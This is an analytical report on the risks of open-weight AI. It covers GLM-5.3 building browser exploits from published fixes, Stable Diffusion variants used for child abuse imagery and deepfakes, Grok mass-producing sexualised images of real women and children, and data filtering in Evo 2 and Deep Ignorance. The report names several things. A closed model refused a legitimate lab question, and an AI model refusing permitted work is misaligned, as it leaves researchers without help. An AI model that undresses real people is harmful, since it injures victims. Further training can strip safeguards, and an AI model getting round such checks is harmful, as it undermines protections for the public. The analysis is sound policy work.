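The $1,000 figure understates what the experiment cost. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including preliminary trials and a realistic test environment, and the six successful attacks account for only about 6% of that. A real attacker might not need all that preparation, but the $1,000 figure doesn't show that any amateur with that much money could have done the same.

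Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of spending. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, but that benchmark gives the model the flaw and tests only one part of the browser. To steal a file from a Chrome user, an attacker has to find a usable flaw and then get past the browser's other protections. Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open model might still succeed.

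The study had no comparison group. Epoch AI did not report what GLM-5.2, a closed model or a human specialist would have achieved with the same budget, so the study does not show how much GLM-5.3 added to the danger. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

### Shortening the patch gap

The experiment does show that the users most at risk are those who install fixes late. If a fix becomes public *G* days before a user installs it, and an attacker needs *E* days to build an exploit, the user is exposed for *G* − *E* days. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If *G* is seven days, a user is never exposed to an attacker who needs three weeks. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days, which would leave the user exposed for at least five.

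KIberblick reports that Epoch AI was especially concerned about home routers and phones, which often wait weeks or months for updates. If the gap is 60 days, cutting *E* from 21 days to two lengthens the exposure from 39 days to 58. Owners of such devices were already at risk before GLM-5.3 and can do little until the manufacturer sends an update.

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, to release them faster, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers normally discuss changes in public. It may also stop being useful, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out a fix from the compiled Windows program without seeing the source code. Epoch AI has not tested whether open models can do this yet.

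### PHP2Shell and the flaws of October

The name "Black October" came from disclosures that included PHP2Shell and one about GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code. People who used the name saw these disclosures as the point when AI's risks to computer security began to turn into real problems.

Lambert describes an exponential rise in known flaws that will take a long time to level off. His best guess is that more people and resources have gone into repairs. He says the disruption has so far affected only those who run large digital products, though this could change.

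None of this is strong evidence against open models. Developers can repair a flaw once it is reported, and a rise in reports may only mean that defenders are searching harder, with closed models as well as open ones. Open models could make the period after a fix is published more dangerous, because attackers could ask GLM-5.3 to build an exploit from the fix, much as Epoch AI did with Firefox. Lambert cites no case of anyone doing this with PHP2Shell.

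### Ability, use and harm

Blaming an open model for an attack requires showing that the model could have done it, that the attackers used it, and that they would have failed or done less damage without it. The tests of GLM-5.3 provide strong evidence only about what the model can do.

Blanco notes that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert mentions a large suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of the month, but he doesn't connect it to any model and points out that thefts from such companies have a long history. The best-documented AI attack of the year, the break-in at Hugging Face, came from a closed model that OpenAI was testing.

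However, the number of known cases is a poor guide to the actual number, because only the attacker has the logs of a privately run copy. Suppose investigators could identify the model in one in twenty of the serious attacks that used it. After twenty such attacks, there would be a 36% chance (0.95^20) that they had never identified it. A lack of attributed attacks therefore rules out a very large number of attacks, but there could still have been quite a few.

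An attacker with a working exploit must take further steps to cause harm. In Lambert's example, someone with the Firefox exploit must still set up a website, get people to visit it, and profit from the stolen files before Mozilla sends out an update. Each step takes work and gives defenders a chance to notice. Criminals who already run large scam operations would find these steps easy, and they may gain more from GLM-5.3 than a newcomer with only the model.

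Researchers could look for harm without identifying the model used in each attack. If GLM-5.3 has made it easier to turn fixes into attacks, exploitation of recently repaired flaws should have risen after August 2026, most of all in software that updates slowly. A much larger percentage increase in monthly attacks on slow-updating software than on fast-updating software would suggest that attackers were making more use of the patch gap. It wouldn't prove that open models were responsible, because closed models improved over the same months.

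### Flaws found for repair

The same abilities can also help defenders. Before releasing the weights, Z.ai tried to get some of that benefit by working with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Some were in Windows, Android and macOS. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity and that a few had gone unnoticed for about 40 years.

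The word "verified" matters because a model can produce far more false alarms than real discoveries. *GLM-5.3* (2026), which the Italian firm noze wrote before the weights came out, cites the CyberGym research paper, whose experiments produced 759 crashes. People checked the crashes by hand and found only nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. If Z.ai's partners checked their findings equally carefully, 2,436 is a substantial contribution to security.

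Anthropic's partners found more than four times as many with Mythos Preview, whose weights aren't public. The totals aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic's partners had longer to search and may have counted differently. But they show that restricted access can provide much of the defensive benefit. Publication helps people whom restricted-access programmes leave out, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software and can now check it without applying for access.

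Finding flaws has also become easier than repairing them. If researchers report 50 flaws a month to a project whose volunteers can repair 30, the backlog grows by 20 a month, and anyone with a similar model may find the same flaws before the volunteers repair them. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to security incidents were already under strain in October. Each repair a project publishes also starts a new patch gap, which lasts until users install the update.

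## Stable Diffusion: widespread abuse of a small image model

The evidence of harm is much stronger for Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, than for GLM-5.3. Stable Diffusion is tiny by comparison, but people have used it and similar models to make sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent.

### What Stability AI published in 2022

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led its development, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI, a London start-up, first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures.

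Later in August 2022, Stability AI publicly released the weights, the code and a model card under a RAIL licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use. The release included a filter for unwanted images, but it ran on the user's own machine, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says that the filter's settings "can be readily adjusted".

The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming PCs already had. Kimi K3's weights take up more than 200 times as much memory. People could also fine-tune Stable Diffusion at home, for instance to imitate a style of drawing, and thousands shared the results. These variants have ordinary uses in art, advertising and animation, but someone can also train one on photographs of a neighbour.

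### Images of child sexual abuse

The most recent detailed figures come from *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to examine child sexual abuse material and get it taken down. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 AI-made videos, up from 13 the year before. They placed 65% of these videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-made images in which analysts recorded the child's sex.

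The overall total rose by only 14% in 2025, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the 2025 total includes all the videos, still images fell by about a third, to 4,600. Stable Diffusion makes still images, so the growth in 2025 probably came mostly from other models. Reports containing such material rose much faster, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

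These counts include only material that analysts found and recognised as AI-made, so they miss images that pass for photographs and anything offenders keep on private devices or share through encrypted services. AI-made material is still a small part of all the abuse material the foundation handles.

The foundation doesn't break its figures down by model, so the number of images that came from Stable Diffusion is unknown. It says that open-source systems, by which it means downloadable ones, "remain the tool of choice" for offenders. These systems run offline, without moderation. Some offenders' forums ban members who use hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company could trace them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 specially trained models on one such forum, some of them made to reproduce the faces of known victims.

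The Internet Watch Foundation says there is no evidence for some people's argument that artificial images could be a harmless substitute for real ones, and many of the artificial images have a real victim. One survivor, whom the foundation calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained models on pictures of her abuse as a small child and given the models away, so new images of her keep appearing.

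### Variants made to depict real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied the labels, descriptions and download counts of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI images. For ethical reasons, they did not run any of the models.

The researchers found 34,439 variants on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", almost all made to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers then manually sorted a narrower set of variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model from Black Forest Labs. About 96% of those that depicted real people targeted women.

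| Model family | Variants examined on Hugging Face | Made to depict real people | Variants examined on Civitai | Made to depict real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux | 1,286 | 186 (14%) | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it shows, while Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them. These different rules probably explain some of the gap between the two sites. But the table exaggerates the gap, because on Civitai the researchers looked only at the kind of variant that people most often use for deepfakes.

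A variant that depicts a real person may not be meant for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had "nude". But makers had good reason to avoid such tags, since Civitai's rules forbade sexual images of real people, and some hinted at the purpose in other ways. The study therefore gives a good count of the variants in circulation, but it can't show how many people used them to make sexual images or how many images they made, since a single download could produce thousands of pictures or none.

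### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it partly on LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, had tried to filter out illegal material. Because the list was public, outsiders could check whether the filtering had worked, much as they can search Olmo 3's training data.

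In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in a large dataset used to train image models. His paper, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied mainly on digital fingerprints. Child protection groups keep databases of fingerprints of known abuse images, so a program can look for matches without anyone viewing the pictures. Thiel also used software to find new candidates, which outside organisations then checked. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that he found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outsiders confirmed 1,008.

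LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It had compared its list with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links. LAION (2024) calls this an upper bound, because many of the links no longer worked. Thiel's team thought its own count was probably "a significant undercount", as The Register's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Taints Image Generators* (2023) reports. Both can be right, because LAION's figure is an upper bound only for images that child protection groups already knew about, and fingerprint matching can't detect an image that nobody has reported. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters rated as suspicious.

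Publishing the data also caused harm. Anyone who had used the list to download the pictures probably held illegal images without knowing it, and survivors had no say in this. But a company that found the same thing in its own private data might not have announced it.

### Why a new list did not change the old models

LAION could correct its dataset because each image had a separate entry. People with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete any entries that LAION removed. The comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images, because the removed entries also include millions of harmless links. LAION can't force anyone to delete the old files, but researchers have a strong reason to, since keeping them could be a crime and deleting them takes little effort.

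A trained model has no such entries. Training on an image makes tiny changes to a great many weights, which billions of other images also change, so nobody can simply delete one image's contribution. Developers can train a new model on cleaner data, but people who want explicit pictures have good reason to keep the old one. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre said of an older version of Stable Diffusion, "We can't take that back" (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*).

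Removing the abuse images might not have made much difference to that version. Thiel wrote in his report that a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex, even if its training data never shows the two together. He thought the abuse images probably still influenced the output, especially for victims whose pictures appeared many times.

### Grok: a hosted model with the same problem

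Keeping a model on company servers doesn't prevent this kind of abuse. xAI runs Grok itself and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with a short request, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later xAI's founder, Elon Musk, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many showed real women and children whom users had asked Grok to undress.

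*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives the New York Times' own estimate and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives some of the figures behind the CCDH estimate.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
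| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images checked | 525,000, by two AI models, with some checked by hand | A random sample of 20,000, with help from AI |
| Whom the count covers | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share that was sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

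The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and did not look at the original photos or establish consent. Many of the pictures may therefore have been legal, and the total can't be compared with the Internet Watch Foundation's 8,029, which includes only criminal material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, which goes further than the evidence.

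Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok's users needed no skill or special hardware to make fake sexual images, and Grok posted the results in public, often where the woman in the picture would see them.

### How late xAI used its control

On 8 January, X limited image creation on its network to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply. About a week later, X said it would stop Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized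 images*.

xAI could change Grok for every user at once, but it waited ten days after launching the feature to set the first limit. By the New York Times' lower estimate, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so acting five days earlier might have prevented about a million. The company could also have set the limits before the launch.

It seems to have prepared very little. Vergnolle cites internal documents that suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

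Regulators have been slower to act than the company. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and some countries temporarily banned Grok. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported in January that Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The European Commission had still not decided its case on 3 December. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform.

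A hosted service at least gives victims and regulators a company to pursue. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Removing models from hosting sites

Thiel wanted reputable sites to stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Runway removed the version it had published, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, a Berkeley researcher had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still there, though Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old code. The removal had little visible effect. Early the next year, Hawkins and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was getting more than 3 million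 downloads a month on Hugging Face, so somebody must have uploaded another copy.

Sites have had more success controlling specialised variants. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child abuse images and was removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making realistic pictures of minors. But Civitai hosted tens of thousands of models for depicting real adults, mostly women, so success seems to depend largely on what a site chooses to enforce. Banning a few busy accounts could also help, since one user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" variants.

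Committed offenders can still trade models on hidden forums, where the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models. Removing models mainly keeps them from people who would use them only if they were easy to find. That may matter a good deal for images of classmates and colleagues, because the people who make these images often have no special skill or criminal contacts.

### Criminal law

Laws can apply to copies of a model that no website controls. In March 2026 the British parliament was close to making it an offence to create, possess or supply a model designed to generate child abuse images. The United States had no federal law against such models, although prosecutors could charge people who made the images. One American district court had ruled that the constitution may protect private possession of AI-made abuse images. The EU was still negotiating rules on the models.

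The police can enforce such laws only if they find the files, and nobody has yet measured whether the laws reduce the abuse. Offenders do respond to the risk of getting caught, since they warn each other on forums against services that keep records. But the same risk pushes them towards downloadable models, which the police find harder to monitor.

On 2 December 2026 an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers must build in adequate safeguards (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). It is too soon to call the ban a failure, but nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available in the EU a day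 after it took effect, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

### App stores and payment firms

Many people make these images through an app or website that runs a model for them, so they never download one. These services need customers to find them and, usually, to pay. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that on the day the ban began, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep the apps off their platforms. App stores can remove an app quickly, but they have no control over an ordinary website.

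Payment firms could refuse to serve sites that charge for undressing people in images, but this would do much less to stop those who share models for free. On Civitai, users had tipped the makers of "Celebrity" model variants about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents per variant, so few of them can have done it for the money.

### Cleaner training data

Stability AI says it now filters unsafe material out of its training data, and O'Brien and Hadero reported in 2023 that newer versions of Stable Diffusion made harmful pictures much harder to produce. This is some evidence that filtering works on a model as published. But users can fine-tune a filtered model on the kind of images its developer left out, or keep using an earlier, unfiltered version.

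The filtered versions will matter more as the old ones start to look dated, because people switch when a better model appears. After Flux came out in August 2024, uploads of "Celebrity" variants to Civitai jumped, and by December 44% of new Flux variants on the site depicted real people. The developers of each new image model therefore have some influence over future abuse.

They could use that influence better if someone tested the models for this ability before release. The British government is giving approved bodies the power to run such tests, and the Internet Watch Foundation wants to be one of them. Testers of a downloadable model would also need to check what it can do after fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because users made most of the variants in the Oxford study by training the models further.

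## Evo 2: publishing a biology model but leaving out some data

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, in February 2025 with Nvidia and researchers from three universities. The developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, then published the weights, the code and all the data they had used. They dealt with the problem before training, whereas Stability AI could not remove what people's copies of Stable Diffusion had already learned.

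### A language model for DNA

A genome is a very long sequence written in four letters. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next token. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the training data contained 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. Training took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The larger version has 40 billion weights and can process a million letters at once, so it can detect links between distant parts of a genome.

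Nobody told the model what any gene does, but it can still judge mutations. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a damaged gene looks improbable to a model that has seen many healthy ones. To score a mutation, researchers calculate

log *P*(mutated sequence) − log *P*(original sequence),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each sequence. A large negative result suggests that the mutation does harm. On variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Arc reports that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones.

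Evo 2 can also write DNA. Its developers used it to design sequences that cells should be able to read in some places but not others, including one whose pattern spells "EVO2" in Morse code. The Microbiologist reports that such patterns worked in mouse and human cells. The same control could one day let doctors switch on a gene therapy in only one organ, such as the liver.

The best-known result is a set of new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes how Arc researchers built the most promising designs in the laboratory and watched working viruses multiply. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) thinks the novelty is overstated and compares the model to one that has memorised a famous poem and recites it with small changes. The blogger also doubts the work will do much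 for medicine, and would still like researchers to stop.

Other teams have built on the published model. One made Evo2HiC, a related model that accounts for how DNA folds and runs about 500 times faster, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Laboratory work is now the slow part, because making long pieces of DNA and putting them into living cells is expensive.

### Testing for a missing ability

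Leaving data out of training doesn't guarantee that a model will lack the corresponding abilities, because it may infer some of the missing information from related material. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues therefore ran three tests on the excluded viruses, which they report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*.

| Test | What a capable model would do | What Evo 2 did |
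|---|---|---|
| Predict the next letter in the viruses' genomes | Predict well | Predicted poorly |
| Judge mutations in proteins from human viruses | Give scores that match laboratory measurements | Gave scores with no correlation to the measurements |
| Write proteins from human viruses when asked | Produce something like the real ones | Produced effectively random sequences |

The first test uses a measure called perplexity. If the model gives the correct letters probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

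exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model's perplexity is 1 if it is always certain and right, and 4 if it gives each of the four letters an equal chance. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses.

The results agree, and the second is especially useful because it compares the model with real experiments. But all three tests measured Evo 2 as published, without further training. OpenAI assumed in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss that attackers would retrain the model, and Brixi and colleagues themselves warn that further training for a specific task might get round the data exclusion. Later research reviewed by Casper and colleagues suggests that leaving out a narrow scientific topic does not give lasting protection.

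The exclusion also prevents Evo 2 from helping scientists who want to know which mutations might let a human virus escape a vaccine. The second test measured very nearly that ability, and Evo 2 showed none.

### Deep Ignorance: the same idea in language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a broader exclusion on ordinary language models. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how strictly the team had filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon.

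The filter had two stages. The first checked each document for words on a list that another language model had compiled from relevant scientific papers. About 92% of the documents in the main training data contained fewer than two of these words and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small model trained on examples labelled by experts selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed words, including a great deal of harmless science.

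The team tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The questions were easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing. The team dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

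The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. This addresses the worry that filtering harms a model's other abilities, at least for small models. None of the models was strong, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the original biology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the excluded subjects, over 10,000 steps. The models still had far less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The team compared filtering with one of the best of these safeguards, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous subjects disrupt its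 internal processing.

| Challenge | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless text | Held | Soon failed |
| Further training on the excluded subjects | Held for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| The answer supplied along with the question | Failed | Held |
| Further training and a supplied answer together | Failed | Failed |

The first row matters for ordinary users because a company that retrains a model on its own documents can accidentally destroy circuit breaking, but it can't accidentally add knowledge that was left out of the model's original training.

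Resistance to 10,000 steps is impressive by the standards of the field, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. That would cost roughly $70 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million. The experiment shows that filtering makes an attack more expensive, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop an attacker with plenty of money and time.

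The team also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong answers would be harder to correct than missing ones. This didn't work and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The team suspects that the false documents taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

Nobody knows how well the method would work on much larger models. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that learn more from each document would need more thorough filtering, and whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless text alone.

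### Material supplied from outside

The third row of the table shows the main gap in data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one twice, once alone and once with the summary attached. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they could still read a scientific text and use facts they had never learned in training.

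Many models now search the web, so this is a realistic weakness. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the material, a person could too, so the model adds little. That is only partly convincing, because a model may also explain a paper, compare it with others and apply it to a particular problem. Filtering does at least prevent a model from supplying knowledge that its user couldn't find.

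The same weakness can be an advantage for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory would then get the full ability without the public getting it too. The developer of an open-weight model can also keep such a database private, but it can't stop users from connecting the model to their own.

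### Do open models make biological attacks easier?

Leaving out data is worthwhile only if AI would help people make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, guided the report.

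The worry about open models is that if they match the abilities of closed models some months later, attackers will be able to use those abilities without the safeguards that closed developers thought they needed.

Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, disagrees. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, he argues that practical obstacles hold attackers back, not a lack of text. Attackers also need hands-on skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and they must get past purchase controls and checks on DNA orders and avoid detection. He adds that closed models can give much of the same written help, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the US government does. He wants Congress to strengthen the physical controls instead of restricting models.

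His recommendation is sensible whichever side is right, because checks on DNA orders work against attackers whether or not they use a model. His point about foreign models is a fair objection to a restriction that applies only in the US, though it doesn't show that open models as a whole are harmless. The comparison with closed models is weaker, because their providers can refuse requests, monitor use and ban users. Frank also describes fear of catastrophe from language models as a niche view in Silicon Valley, which is hard to reconcile with the precautions OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all taken.

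Frank's barriers are a reason to think the risk is low, but AI could still multiply it. Suppose an attacker has a chance *a* of getting the necessary knowledge and a chance *b* of then succeeding in the laboratory. The chance of overall success is *a* × *b*. If *b* is 1%, the overall chance can't exceed 1%, however much AI raises *a*. But if AI triples *a*, it also triples the overall chance. How much that matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do.

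Scientists at SecureBio, the non-profit that tested gpt-oss, also think people overrate the practical barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine laboratory skills, which they say a beginner can learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, which takes years. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that security should not depend on novices lacking routine skills.

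Caution can also hinder legitimate research. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about preparing clinical samples, while open-weight models answered it. A specialist scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The test involved only one question and one judge, but the case resembles what happened to Hugging Face's security staff. The critics would point out that the open models would presumably have answered anyone.

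### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Test scores suggest that AI could help beginners a great deal. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI beat both novices with only the internet and experts on biology tasks done at a computer.

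*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial in a real laboratory, found much less. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stand in for part of the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

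Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The AI group did get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

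The trial supports Frank less than it first appears to. People with plenty of information still failed at the bench, but researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation later reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks, and *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave bad advice. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used the right materials and method. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41%, so poor manual skill explains less of the failure than the original analysis suggested.

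Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a new trial could find a larger effect. The participants used closed models without safety filters, which is roughly the access someone has after downloading an open model's weights. Today's best open models score well above the closed models from mid-2025 on general tests. Repeating the trial with Kimi K3 would give a much better estimate of the present risk than the 2025 results do.

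Neither trial provides much evidence about Evo 2, which doesn't explain anything to beginners. Using the DNA sequences it writes requires training and a laboratory. Frank's argument is weakest for the people most able to misuse such a model, because they already have the practical skills he regards as the main barrier.

### When the data is the sensitive part

Evo 2 counts as a fully open model because its developers published all the data they trained it on. As a precaution, they left the viruses out of that data. The exclusion is easier to trust because anyone can search the published data and check that the viruses are missing. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large developers say they filter harmful material from their training data, but that none gives precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked.

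Evo 2's developers could safely publish the whole model only because they were willing to do without the ability to model human viruses. If they had wanted that ability, the weights would have contained it, and the data would have let others train it into a different model. Withholding only the weights or only the data would still have let others obtain it.

Olmo 3 did not pose this problem because its training data is mostly ordinary web pages, and no single part of it gives a model a dangerous skill. In biology, a small, specialised dataset can matter far more than its size suggests, especially if it contains unpublished laboratory results.

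Some researchers already share data only on request. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a tool that uses Evo 2 to look for warning signs in DNA from mixed samples. The researchers could build it because Arc had published the weights, but they kept their own code and data private to prevent misuse, and offer access on request after a review. People without access can't check how well the tool performs. The scientific papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to make their word list are also available only to researchers who apply.

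The Open Source Initiative's compromise for private data lets developers publish a detailed description instead, but that doesn't solve this problem. A good description of medical records is safe because the harm comes from exposing the patients. Data on dangerous viruses is harmful because of what people could build with it, and a description good enough to meet the Initiative's definition would help them build an equivalent system.

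## European and American rules: which openness earns an exemption

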